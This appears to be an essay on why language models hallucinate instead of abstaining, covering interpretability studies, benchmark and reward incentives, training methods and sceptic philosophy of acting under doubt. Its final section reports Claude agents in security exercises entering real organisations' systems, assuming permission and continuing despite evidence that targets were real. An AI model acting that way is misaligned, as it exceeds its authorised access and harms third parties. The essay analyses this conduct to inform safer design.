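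The second prediction failed. When the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, models switched to answering on 31.7% of the questions and to abstaining on only 3.4%. Only Gemma 3 4B switched to abstaining more often than to answering.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 for equally large random groups of other components. This loss of information explains why the decisions got worse, but not why they shifted towards answering.

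The way components are labelled may explain part of the shift. A component counts as "commitment-promoting" if it contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that contributes −0.3 on answerable questions and −1.5 on unanswerable ones would therefore get the label, even though it always favours abstaining and removing it would make the model answer more. However, strengthening such components should make models abstain more, whereas moderate strengthening cut false abstention from 0.320 to 0.210 and raised unsupported commitment from 0.296 to 0.418.

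Another possible explanation is that the test counts every token outside the list of 17 as an answer. If a model that has lost important components favours some irrelevant word, the test would count that as commitment. The same scoring rule could also affect another result. When the researchers multiplied the output of the commitment-promoting components by 100 or more, false abstention nearly disappeared, but doing the same to the abstention-promoting components did not eliminate unsupported commitment. They conclude that the push to abstain is inherently weaker. But such extreme changes may just disrupt the model, and the test would count most of the resulting nonsense as answers.

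### A classifier that reads the circuit

The circuit may be useful even if the labels are imperfect. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable. The model adds these contributions together, which loses information about which component each came from. In one example, a single component in Llama 3.2 3B contributed +8.27 to the margin and outweighed many smaller signs that the question was unanswerable.

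The classifier raised the accuracy of decisions to answer or abstain from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut false abstention from 0.320 to 0.127. A similar classifier trained on random components outside the circuit reached only about 69%, so the improvement did not come just from training on labelled examples. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses a model's activations without first finding a circuit, reached about 79%, so the useful information is evidently not confined to the circuit.

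Most of the improvement came from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined. Since half of the questions were answerable, the reported figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the classifier let through fell only from about 30% to 25%. On the questions with a missing document, the classifier sometimes increased this share. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's own margin favoured answering 54 of 250 answerable questions and 3 of 250 unanswerable ones, and the classifier raised these numbers to 207 and 64. Even if every extra answer to an answerable question were correct, this would be an improvement only if one unsupported answer did less harm than about 2.5 correct answers did good.

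The scoring also depends on which questions count as unanswerable. In another example, Ministral 3B read in a passage about a Scottish election that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats. Asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", it replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This reply counts as unsupported commitment, but it correctly rejected the question's false assumption, which was arguably more helpful than abstaining.

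The researchers found similar circuits in two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, where the classifier improved accuracy by an average of 6.3 points on new sets of questions. They acknowledge that their list of tokens may miss some ways of abstaining, and that they only partly understand what happens once a model starts writing. They can also explain what the circuit's components do as a group, but not the role of every component.

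### When a name seems familiar

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, handles questions about people. They identified groups of activations, called features, that correspond to recognisable ideas. Some of these features represented being unable to answer, and they seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked a question. When the model recognised a name, other features suppressed them.

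The model recognised Michael Jordan's name and answered "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it answered that it could not find a record of him. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact it needs. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for a known answer were active, apparently because the model recognized Karpathy's name rather than because it had information about his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

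According to Anthropic, a model abstains unless something stops it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the opposite default, in which the model answers. Both accounts could be true of different models or questions. Anthropic's examples concern what a model remembers about people, whereas many of the other study's questions came with a passage to read. Anthropic also studied only a few prompts and had to intervene quite strongly to change the model's behaviour. Activating the features for an unknown name, for instance, was not enough to make it decline the question about Michael Jordan.

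### False answers that look like knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues studied only failures on unanswerable questions. Language models also give many false answers to answerable questions, and the signs of ignorance can be much weaker in those cases.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in text. A model could use this association to say correctly that Obama taught law in Chicago, or falsely that he was born there. In both cases, it would be recalling something it had learned about Obama. If it says that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is probably guessing a city.

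To tell these errors apart, the researchers stopped models from using information about the person or thing in the question and measured how much their predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. They then tested how well various measures could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B:

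| Measure | AUROC for unassociated errors | AUROC for associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the final token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The model's probabilities were useless for detecting associated errors, and the probe was not much better. After being trained to decline, the model declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. The boundary between the two groups is somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers tested only two small models. But Tan and colleagues found much the same with mistakes that a model repeats every time.

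Associated errors also made up 14% of the model's answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% of those about the least popular. This fits Anthropic's finding about familiar names, because a familiar name is likely to bring up associations even when the model lacks the right fact.

### How far this resembles Descartes' error

Descartes thought that people go wrong when they judge matters they do not clearly understand, and some hallucinations are similar. A classifier that uses information from inside a language model can decide better than the model whether to answer, so on at least some questions the model answers despite usable signs that it should not.

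However, these experiments provide little evidence of anything like a separate will. Kumaran and colleagues describe two stages but do not say how the network carries them out. In the commit-abstain circuit, the pushes towards answering and abstaining are parts of the same sum. In Claude, one group of features suppresses another. This is closer to Spinoza's view that only another idea can prevent a person from affirming an idea.

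A designer does not have to decide which philosopher was right. If a model's activations contain a sign that it does not know the answer, a separate component can detect that sign and stop the answer. But if the model has learned to associate Obama's birth with Chicago, there may be no clear sign. The designer then needs evidence from outside the model, such as a biography that gives his birthplace as Honolulu.

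## Training and scoring that reward guessing

Language models often answer questions even when their activations contain signs that they should not. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers train and score them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which makes some false answers statistically unavoidable. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but developers judge models mostly by accuracy, which gives credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

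### Why a pretrained model makes errors

A model that learns from false statements will repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would also make errors if everything in its training data were true. They compare generating valid text with classifying text as valid or not. A language model can do both, because it gives every text a probability, and we can treat a text as valid if its probability is high enough. Generating valid text must therefore be hard when classifying it is hard.

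They make these assumptions:

1. There is a finite set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors. The training data contain only valid texts.
2. In the classification test, half the texts come from the same distribution as the training data, and the other half are random errors, all equally likely.
3. The model classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/E.

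They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces texts above the cut-off and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from both kinds of misclassification. If the model misclassifies an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E. If the model rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the test, those texts make up 20% of the training distribution. A calibrated model must therefore produce low-probability texts about 20% of the time. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most V/E, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest must be errors.

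Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a man who isn't in its training data, and that texts of the kind it was trained on always give a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, each falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies them all as errors and gets half of the test wrong. The lower bound on its error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

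A model that always said "I don't know" would escape the bound. That reply never occurs in the training distribution, so the model's δ would be 1. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training data better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

Some errors arise because the model is the wrong type. Older language models predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not use the word "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" as the ending of "She lost it and was completely out of". If "he" and "she" are equally common, such a model must choose the wrong pronoun at least half the time. Modern models can use the whole sentence, but they still miscount the letters in words because they process tokens instead of letters.

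### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from a pattern. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. With N training examples, and at least E wrong answers to every question, there is at least a 99% chance that

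error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The unavoidable errors concern birthdays the model has never seen, since it could memorise one it has seen once. The singleton rate estimates how common those unseen birthdays are, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of the 1,000 butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species there, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues point out that the answers to unseen questions have no effect on training, so we can imagine someone choosing them afterwards. The model can classify those answers no better than a coin toss. It therefore misclassifies half of the unseen 20%, or 10% overall, and doubling that gives an error rate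 of 20%.

The correction terms matter for small datasets. With a million examples, the term containing N is about 0.12, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%, even if δ is zero. That minimum rises to about 18% with 100 million examples. The bound is nearly exact in this setting, since a calibrated model that memorised every answer it saw and guessed the rest would have an error rate close to the singleton rate.

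Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the bound because training data mention capitals many times. The bound does not explain why models invent references to books and articles, since real references also tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. With no penalty for errors, a model gets the best expected score by always guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. OpenAI says that greater accuracy will not remove this incentive, because some questions will always be unanswerable.

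Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, a grader following its instructions might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 but give a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

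| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each error subtracted one point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. When the researchers told both models to answer every question, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

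### Telling a model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. For instance, a prompt might state a confidence threshold of 75% and the matching credit for abstaining. A model can then guess on one test and abstain on another, as students do.

They tested this on the SimpleQA questions with a simple safeguard. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. When the scoring allowed no credit for abstaining and the prompt stated this, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The table shows each model's average score without the safeguard and then with it:

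| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard under the usual scoring, but would adopt it when the prompt stated the scoring rule. The safeguard also scored better with stated penalties of 3 and 9.

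The gains in the "no penalty" column are less impressive than they look, because the safeguard could not abstain there. When scoring subtracted a point for each error but the prompt did not mention this, the safeguard also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. If the prompt states the penalty, the safeguard no longer lowers accuracy, and models can adapt to the penalty. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the safeguard.

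The models did not adapt enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Other researchers found that models responded even less to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 leading models of penalties of up to 100 points on questions in school mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that abstention stayed low as penalties rose, which made the models' scores strongly negative.

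A prompt can make a model abstain more, but its abstention may still not depend on how likely it is to be correct. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

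With the added line and a threshold of 50%, the models answered only 7% of the questions. Moon also asked them whether their answers were correct, used known answers to convert their replies into probabilities, and had a separate program apply the threshold. This program answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The models' assessments thus contained useful information that their abstentions largely did not reflect. But the conversion did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia collection and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, the program did worse than if it had abstained on every question.

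### Training on examples of "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach abstention is to collect questions that a model gets wrong and train it to answer them with "I don't know". *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compares this with a method that needs no answer key and instead picks questions on which the model gave its own answer a low probability. The two methods showed no detectable difference in the rate of false answers. With the second method, the model's abstentions replaced about seven wrong answers for every correct one. How good that ratio is depends on how often the model is wrong, because a model that was wrong seven times in eight would achieve it by abstaining at random.

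Models can learn the phrase from such examples without learning when to use it. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 7B to answer trivia questions only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. The training examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, the model should have answered more than at 50%, but it answered 17% of the questions instead of 31%. At 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions, but more than 93% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".

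The model was also no better at choosing which questions to decline than a rule based on how accurately other models answered them. It seems to have learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones it could answer. After training with four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still answered almost all of them when asked for a short reply. The original training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, although Moon trained that model only once.

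### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce those that earn high rewards. Developers often give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a small Qwen model to solve puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, using a different error penalty for each copy.

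With no penalty for wrong answers, the model was wrong about 15% of the time. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut the error rate below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

The results were less striking on competition mathematics, where a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but also cut correct answers from about 89% to 63%. This is an improvement only if one wrong answer does more harm than about three correct answers do good.

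Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a model can end up declining every question. Suppose it answers with probability s. In their analysis, the reward's push on s and the usual pull back towards the original model are both multiplied by s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. By then, little can make the model start answering again. Meanwhile, its average reward has risen from below zero towards zero, so training seems to be going well.

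This collapse happens only when answering everything loses points on average and the same internal signal controls abstention across questions, so that learning to decline hard questions also makes the model more likely to decline easy ones. Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve, so its "I don't know" no longer distinguished what it knew from what it didn't.

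Training one model to follow any stated penalty is harder still. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems, the abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces earlier failures to GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting their average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

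Suppose six of eight attempts abstain and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each wrong answer gets a normalized reward of (−1 + 0.25)/0.43, or about −1.7. With a penalty of 9, the average and the standard deviation are both nine times as large, so each wrong answer still gets about −1.7. The model cannot learn from this group that the larger penalty matters more.

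He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down rewards at high targets, so that the largest penalties didn't dominate training. As the stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. These averages imply that the model would have correctly answered a little under half of the extra questions it declined, so it chose which questions to decline better than random.

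*CalibraRL* (2026) points out that a fixed reward also treats a well-supported answer and a lucky guess alike. Its method accounts for the model's confidence and rewards abstaining more on questions where the model's other attempts tend to fail.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose that a model should always answer during training and report its confidence, leaving abstention to a threshold applied afterwards. They reward correct answers and also score the confidence c as 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets the highest average confidence score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 70%, reporting 70% scores 0.79 on average, while reporting 100% scores 0.70 and reporting 50% scores 0.75.

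A model can score fairly well by reporting its average accuracy every time. If it is right 40% of the time and always reports 40%, its average score is 0.76. Something similar happened when Moon trained OLMo 3 with examples of suitable confidence levels instead of rewards. Two of three training runs produced models that reported 29% confidence for almost every answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same training produced more varied and useful confidence reports.

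### One example that changes when a model abstains

A model that already recognises unanswerable questions may need very little training. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used a single problem about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the initial rate. Qwen3 models often wrote in their reasoning that this rate was missing, then made one up and gave an exact price.

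The training used no correct answers. A frozen copy of the model received the problem with an instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. The model being trained received only the problem and made 32 attempts at each of ten steps. After each step, Li and Gu adjusted it to make its word probabilities more like those of the frozen copy. They then tested Qwen3-4B on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science:

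| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions it got right | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Unanswerable questions it declined | 47.0% | 86.1% |
| False abstention | 0% | 3.2% |

If the model had merely learned to say "unanswerable" more often, we would expect many more false abstentions. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement, so the improvement depended on the missing information. The model could already distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and training taught it to act on that distinction. A probe trained on the original model separated the two kinds of question almost equally well before and after training (AUROC 0.957 and 0.955). But when the model's reasoning had identified a problem with the question, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

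The choice of example also mattered. The payphone problem raised overall accuracy from 66.9% to 86.6%, but six other problems gave between 66.7% and 83.9%. Simply including the instruction in each prompt gave 81.9%. Li and Gu found that longer training gradually increased false abstention on difficult science questions, where gaps in the model's knowledge may resemble missing information. The method wouldn't help much when a model gives the wrong birthplace with high confidence, because neither the model nor its frozen copy would show any uncertainty.

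### Objections to the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so even a model that followed stated penalties perfectly would have to infer the penalty for a wrong answer from an ordinary question about medicine or film. Tests could use hidden penalties suited to each question, but someone would have to decide how harmful each error is. A company can put a default threshold in its chatbot's instructions, though Moon's results suggest that it should check whether the chatbot follows it.

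They also accept that their scoring ignores hedged answers. "I think it was 1998, but I'm not sure" may be more useful than "1998" or "I don't know". If a grader marks the hedged answer only as right or wrong, the model gains nothing by expressing doubt, and if wrong answers carry a heavy penalty, it should withhold even a useful guess.

The lower bounds apply only to pretraining. After further training, a chatbot can avoid them by abstaining where its training text would give an answer. The claim that later training fails because of accuracy scores therefore needs separate evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability to recall a fact and the incentive to answer as causes, but do not separate their effects empirically. Their SimpleQA experiment shows what an accuracy-minded developer would prefer, but does not establish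 what developers have done. Experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, because changing only the penalty greatly changed how often the models guessed.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses another explanation, which is that models are trained on human ratings and people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. It also describes a proof that no language model can match every computable source of correct answers on all inputs. Even "I don't know" seems to count as a failure in this proof, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's view that models can avoid false answers by abstaining.

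### What benchmark makers have changed

Some evaluators now penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It also uses a net score, from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer. Under this kind of scoring, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident, a threshold that is still too low for questions about drug doses.

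Kalai and colleagues wanted to change the main scores, because a separate test of hallucination is easy to ignore. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by including AA-Omniscience in version 4.0 of its headline Intelligence Index. That version also includes GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which Kalai and colleagues list among the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. In version 5.0, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

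This weighting can discourage guessing even though accuracy counts for more. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines to answer the rest. If the two percentages enter the index directly, one more correct answer raises the index by 0.1 points. A wrong answer turns one of the 50 abstentions into a hallucination, which raises the hallucination rate by 2 percentage points and lowers the index by 0.1 points. The model should therefore guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

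## What to do while judgment is withheld

A person who suspends judgment about whether a bridge is safe still has to cross it or stay where she is. When Arcesilaus argued that it is irrational to assent to anything, the Stoics objected that someone who never assents cannot act. Historians call this the inaction objection. An AI system that withholds an answer faces a smaller version of it, because the user still needs something done.

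### Acting without assent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms of the charge against withholding assent. One is that people cannot act without assent, because they act only after accepting that something suits their nature. The other is that they cannot live well without it, because a good life depends on knowing what is good and bad.

Arcesilaus answered the objection that action requires assent by pointing out that the Stoics themselves explained animal behaviour without it. An animal sees something that suits it and goes after it. He thought that an impression and an impulse are enough for people too, and that assent adds only a chance of error. In *Adversus Coloten*, Plutarch defends him against the Epicurean philosopher Colotes and explains why someone who withholds assent goes to the baths rather than to a mountain, and leaves by the door instead of walking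 into the wall. The bath still looks to him like a bath and the door like a door, because suspending judgment removes his opinions without changing his impressions.

The Stoics could reply that this describes a dog better than a responsible adult, since they defined voluntary action by assent. Arcesilaus's answer to the second charge leaves more room for reason. The Stoics called an action appropriate if it can be reasonably defended afterwards, and he argued that people can follow what is reasonable without believing that it is right. For example, a doctor who wasn't certain that the standard treatment would work can still defend giving it, even if the patient dies.

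For the Stoics, a defence of an action is reasonable only if it agrees with the sage's knowledge of good and bad. If nothing can be known, Arcesilaus can't use their standard. This problem matters less if he was only showing the Stoics what followed from their own premises.

### Checking as much as time allows

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), Carneades argued that people can act on persuasive impressions, even though these may be false. They can test an impression by looking for conflicts with their other impressions or for something wrong with the conditions in which it arose. How much they test depends on the time they have and the importance of the matter, but no amount of testing rules out error.

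Sextus illustrates this with a man who sees a coiled shape in a dark room. He jumps over it because it might be a snake. When he turns back and sees that it isn't moving, he begins to think it is a rope. But snakes also lie still in cold weather, so he prods it with a stick before he picks it up. In another of Sextus's examples, a man fleeing from enemies has an impression that more of them are waiting in a ditch ahead. He has no time to test the impression, so he turns aside.

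Carneades argued that even the wise hold opinions, but he also sometimes said that they follow persuasive impressions without assenting to them. In *Living in Doubt*, Obdrzalek (2006) asks whether Carneades held this theory himself or only used it to answer the inaction objection. Either way, the theory improves on Arcesilaus's first reply because it explains how someone without certainty can act more or less carefully.

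### Customs and provisional rules

The Pyrrhonists, a separate school of sceptics, relied on appearances and habit. In the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which LibreTexts' *Pyrrhonism* reproduces in translation, Sextus grants that honey appears sweet but suspends judgment about whether it really is. He says sceptics follow the ordinary rules of life because "we cannot remain wholly inactive". Their perceptions and thoughts guide them, and hunger drives them to eat. They follow laws and customs, and do their work as they were trained to.

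Following habit works well for ordinary decisions, but it gives no guidance in a situation nobody has met before. It can also be a poor guide in familiar situations, since a custom may be cruel. A sceptic who follows a cruel custom has avoided judging whether it is right, but still shares responsibility for what happens.

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes sets himself rules that he can later replace, comparing himself to someone who needs somewhere to live while rebuilding his house. He will obey his country's laws and customs, follow moderate opinions, and try to change his desires before trying to change the world. He prefers moderate opinions partly because, if they are wrong, they will leave him closer to the right path than extreme ones would. He also avoids promises that would limit his freedom to change his mind.

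Another of Descartes's rules was to stick to a course of action once he had chosen it, even if his reasons were doubtful. Travellers lost in a forest should walk straight in one direction, he says, because they will at least come out somewhere, whereas if they keep turning they may never leave. This is good advice if nothing new turns up, but the travellers should stop if they reach a cliff.

When he was seeking the truth, Descartes rejected anything he could doubt in the least, but he let doubtful opinions guide his conduct. He gave the example of travellers lost in a forest, who should keep walking in one direction and don't need to believe that the nearest village lies ahead.

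### Acting on a claim and accepting it

Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 30% chance of rain is acting on the possibility of rain without accepting that it will rain. If she had accepted it, she might have cancelled her picnic. Likewise, the man with the stick takes precautions that make sense whether he is looking at a snake or a rope.

A system can avoid committing to a claim by choosing an action that would still be defensible if the claim were false. This is harder when the action is drastic. If a program permanently deletes a file because it is probably a duplicate, the program has relied on that claim as fully as if it had asserted it, even if it wrote "probably" in its log.

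Suppose someone tells an assistant to delete her old holiday photos, and it isn't clear which ones she means. The assistant has several choices:

| Choice | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | Asks whether "old" means before 2020 | She doesn't remember, or is tired of questions |
| Search | Looks for the phrase in her earlier messages | The messages don't settle it |
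| Run a check | Confirms that every photo has a backup | The list of backups is out of date |
| Pass the case to a person | Refers a shared album to the relative who manages it | The relative approves the request without looking |
| Give a partial or conditional answer | Lists what it would delete if "old" means before 2020 | She still has to decide |
| Take a reversible step | Moves the photos to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | Nobody looks in the bin in time |
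| Stop | Leaves the photos alone and tells her so | Her phone stays full |

While it withholds judgment, an assistant can continue the inquiry by asking, searching or checking. Friedman thinks anyone who suspends judgment is still inquiring. The assistant can also take a reversible step, which resembles Descartes' moderate opinions because it keeps a mistake small. It can combine these choices, for instance by moving photos to the bin and then asking the user about them.

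### What a check is worth

A check uses up time, money or the user's patience, so it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose again that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, so the threshold for answering is 75% confidence. A system with 80% confidence in its candidate answer then scores 0.2 points on average if it answers now. If a check is sure to reveal the right answer, the system will score 1 point minus a deduction for the time, money or patience used. It should run the check if that deduction is less than 0.8 points.

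Many checks reveal only whether the candidate answer is right. After such a check, the system answers in the 80% of cases where the candidate passes and withholds in the rest, for an average score of 0.8. That is 0.6 higher than the average for answering immediately, so the check is worth running only if the penalty for using it is less than 0.6.

For a candidate with probability p and an error penalty of L, a perfect check of this kind is worth the smaller of p and L(1 − p). Below the threshold, it lets the system give correct answers that it would have withheld, which is worth p. Above the threshold, it prevents errors, which is worth L(1 − p). With L = 3, this gives:

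| Confidence | Best score without a check | Value of learning the right answer | Value of learning whether the candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Checking a candidate answer is most useful when confidence is exactly at the threshold, where it is least clear whether the system should answer.

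Real checks make mistakes. If a check passes 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones, the system with 80% confidence scores 0.76 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.73, so the check is worth 0.53. If the checker makes many of the same errors as the system and passes half of the wrong candidates, the check's value falls to 0.26. A check is worth nothing if the system would do the same thing whatever the result.

The calculation also supports Carneades' advice to test important matters more. After the candidate passes the better of these two checks, the system's confidence rises to 98.7%. Even a perfect second check would then add only about 0.04 points on average. But if an error loses 99 points, the threshold is 99%, and the system still can't answer without a second check.

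### Agents that act on an assumption

An agent takes actions as well as answering questions, so it can do harm while a question is still open. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had to find hidden information belonging to fictional targets. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

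In two of the incidents, the models described the real internet as a simulation. In the other two, they assumed the systems they reached were part of the exercise. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it thought Claude had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that it should not have drawn such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said.

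The instructions initially gave the models some warrant for their assumption, but later evidence counted against it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had to say whether the system was real, while the original often ignored the question. But the original described 72% of the results as part of a simulation.

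A check helps little if the system interprets the result in favour of what it was already doing. Another model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped to test whether the internet was real but reached the wrong conclusion. It counted 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece counted 66%.

Anthropic also reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the environment was real. The model became more likely to say that the environment might be real, but no less likely to continue. It abandoned its original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered this estimate to 1–2% and did not change its action. If harming an outsider is 99 times as bad as completing the task is good, the model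 would need to be more than 99% sure that the target was simulated, so neither estimate justified continuing.

The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 was different, because the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic reran the moment when the model found the company, the model engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the system was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit instruction to stay out cut it to zero. The model had barely considered whether it had permission, which was the question that mattered.

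Designers can help by making it easy to stop. A stop command has to work, and it is most useful before the agent has found another way to continue. The research model lost contact with its assigned target and then searched elsewhere. Anthropic added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty and reran the model from the point where it lost contact. The model used the command within four steps every time. In reruns that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten steps only 40% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but a software fault kept it running, and it went on to enter a real system.

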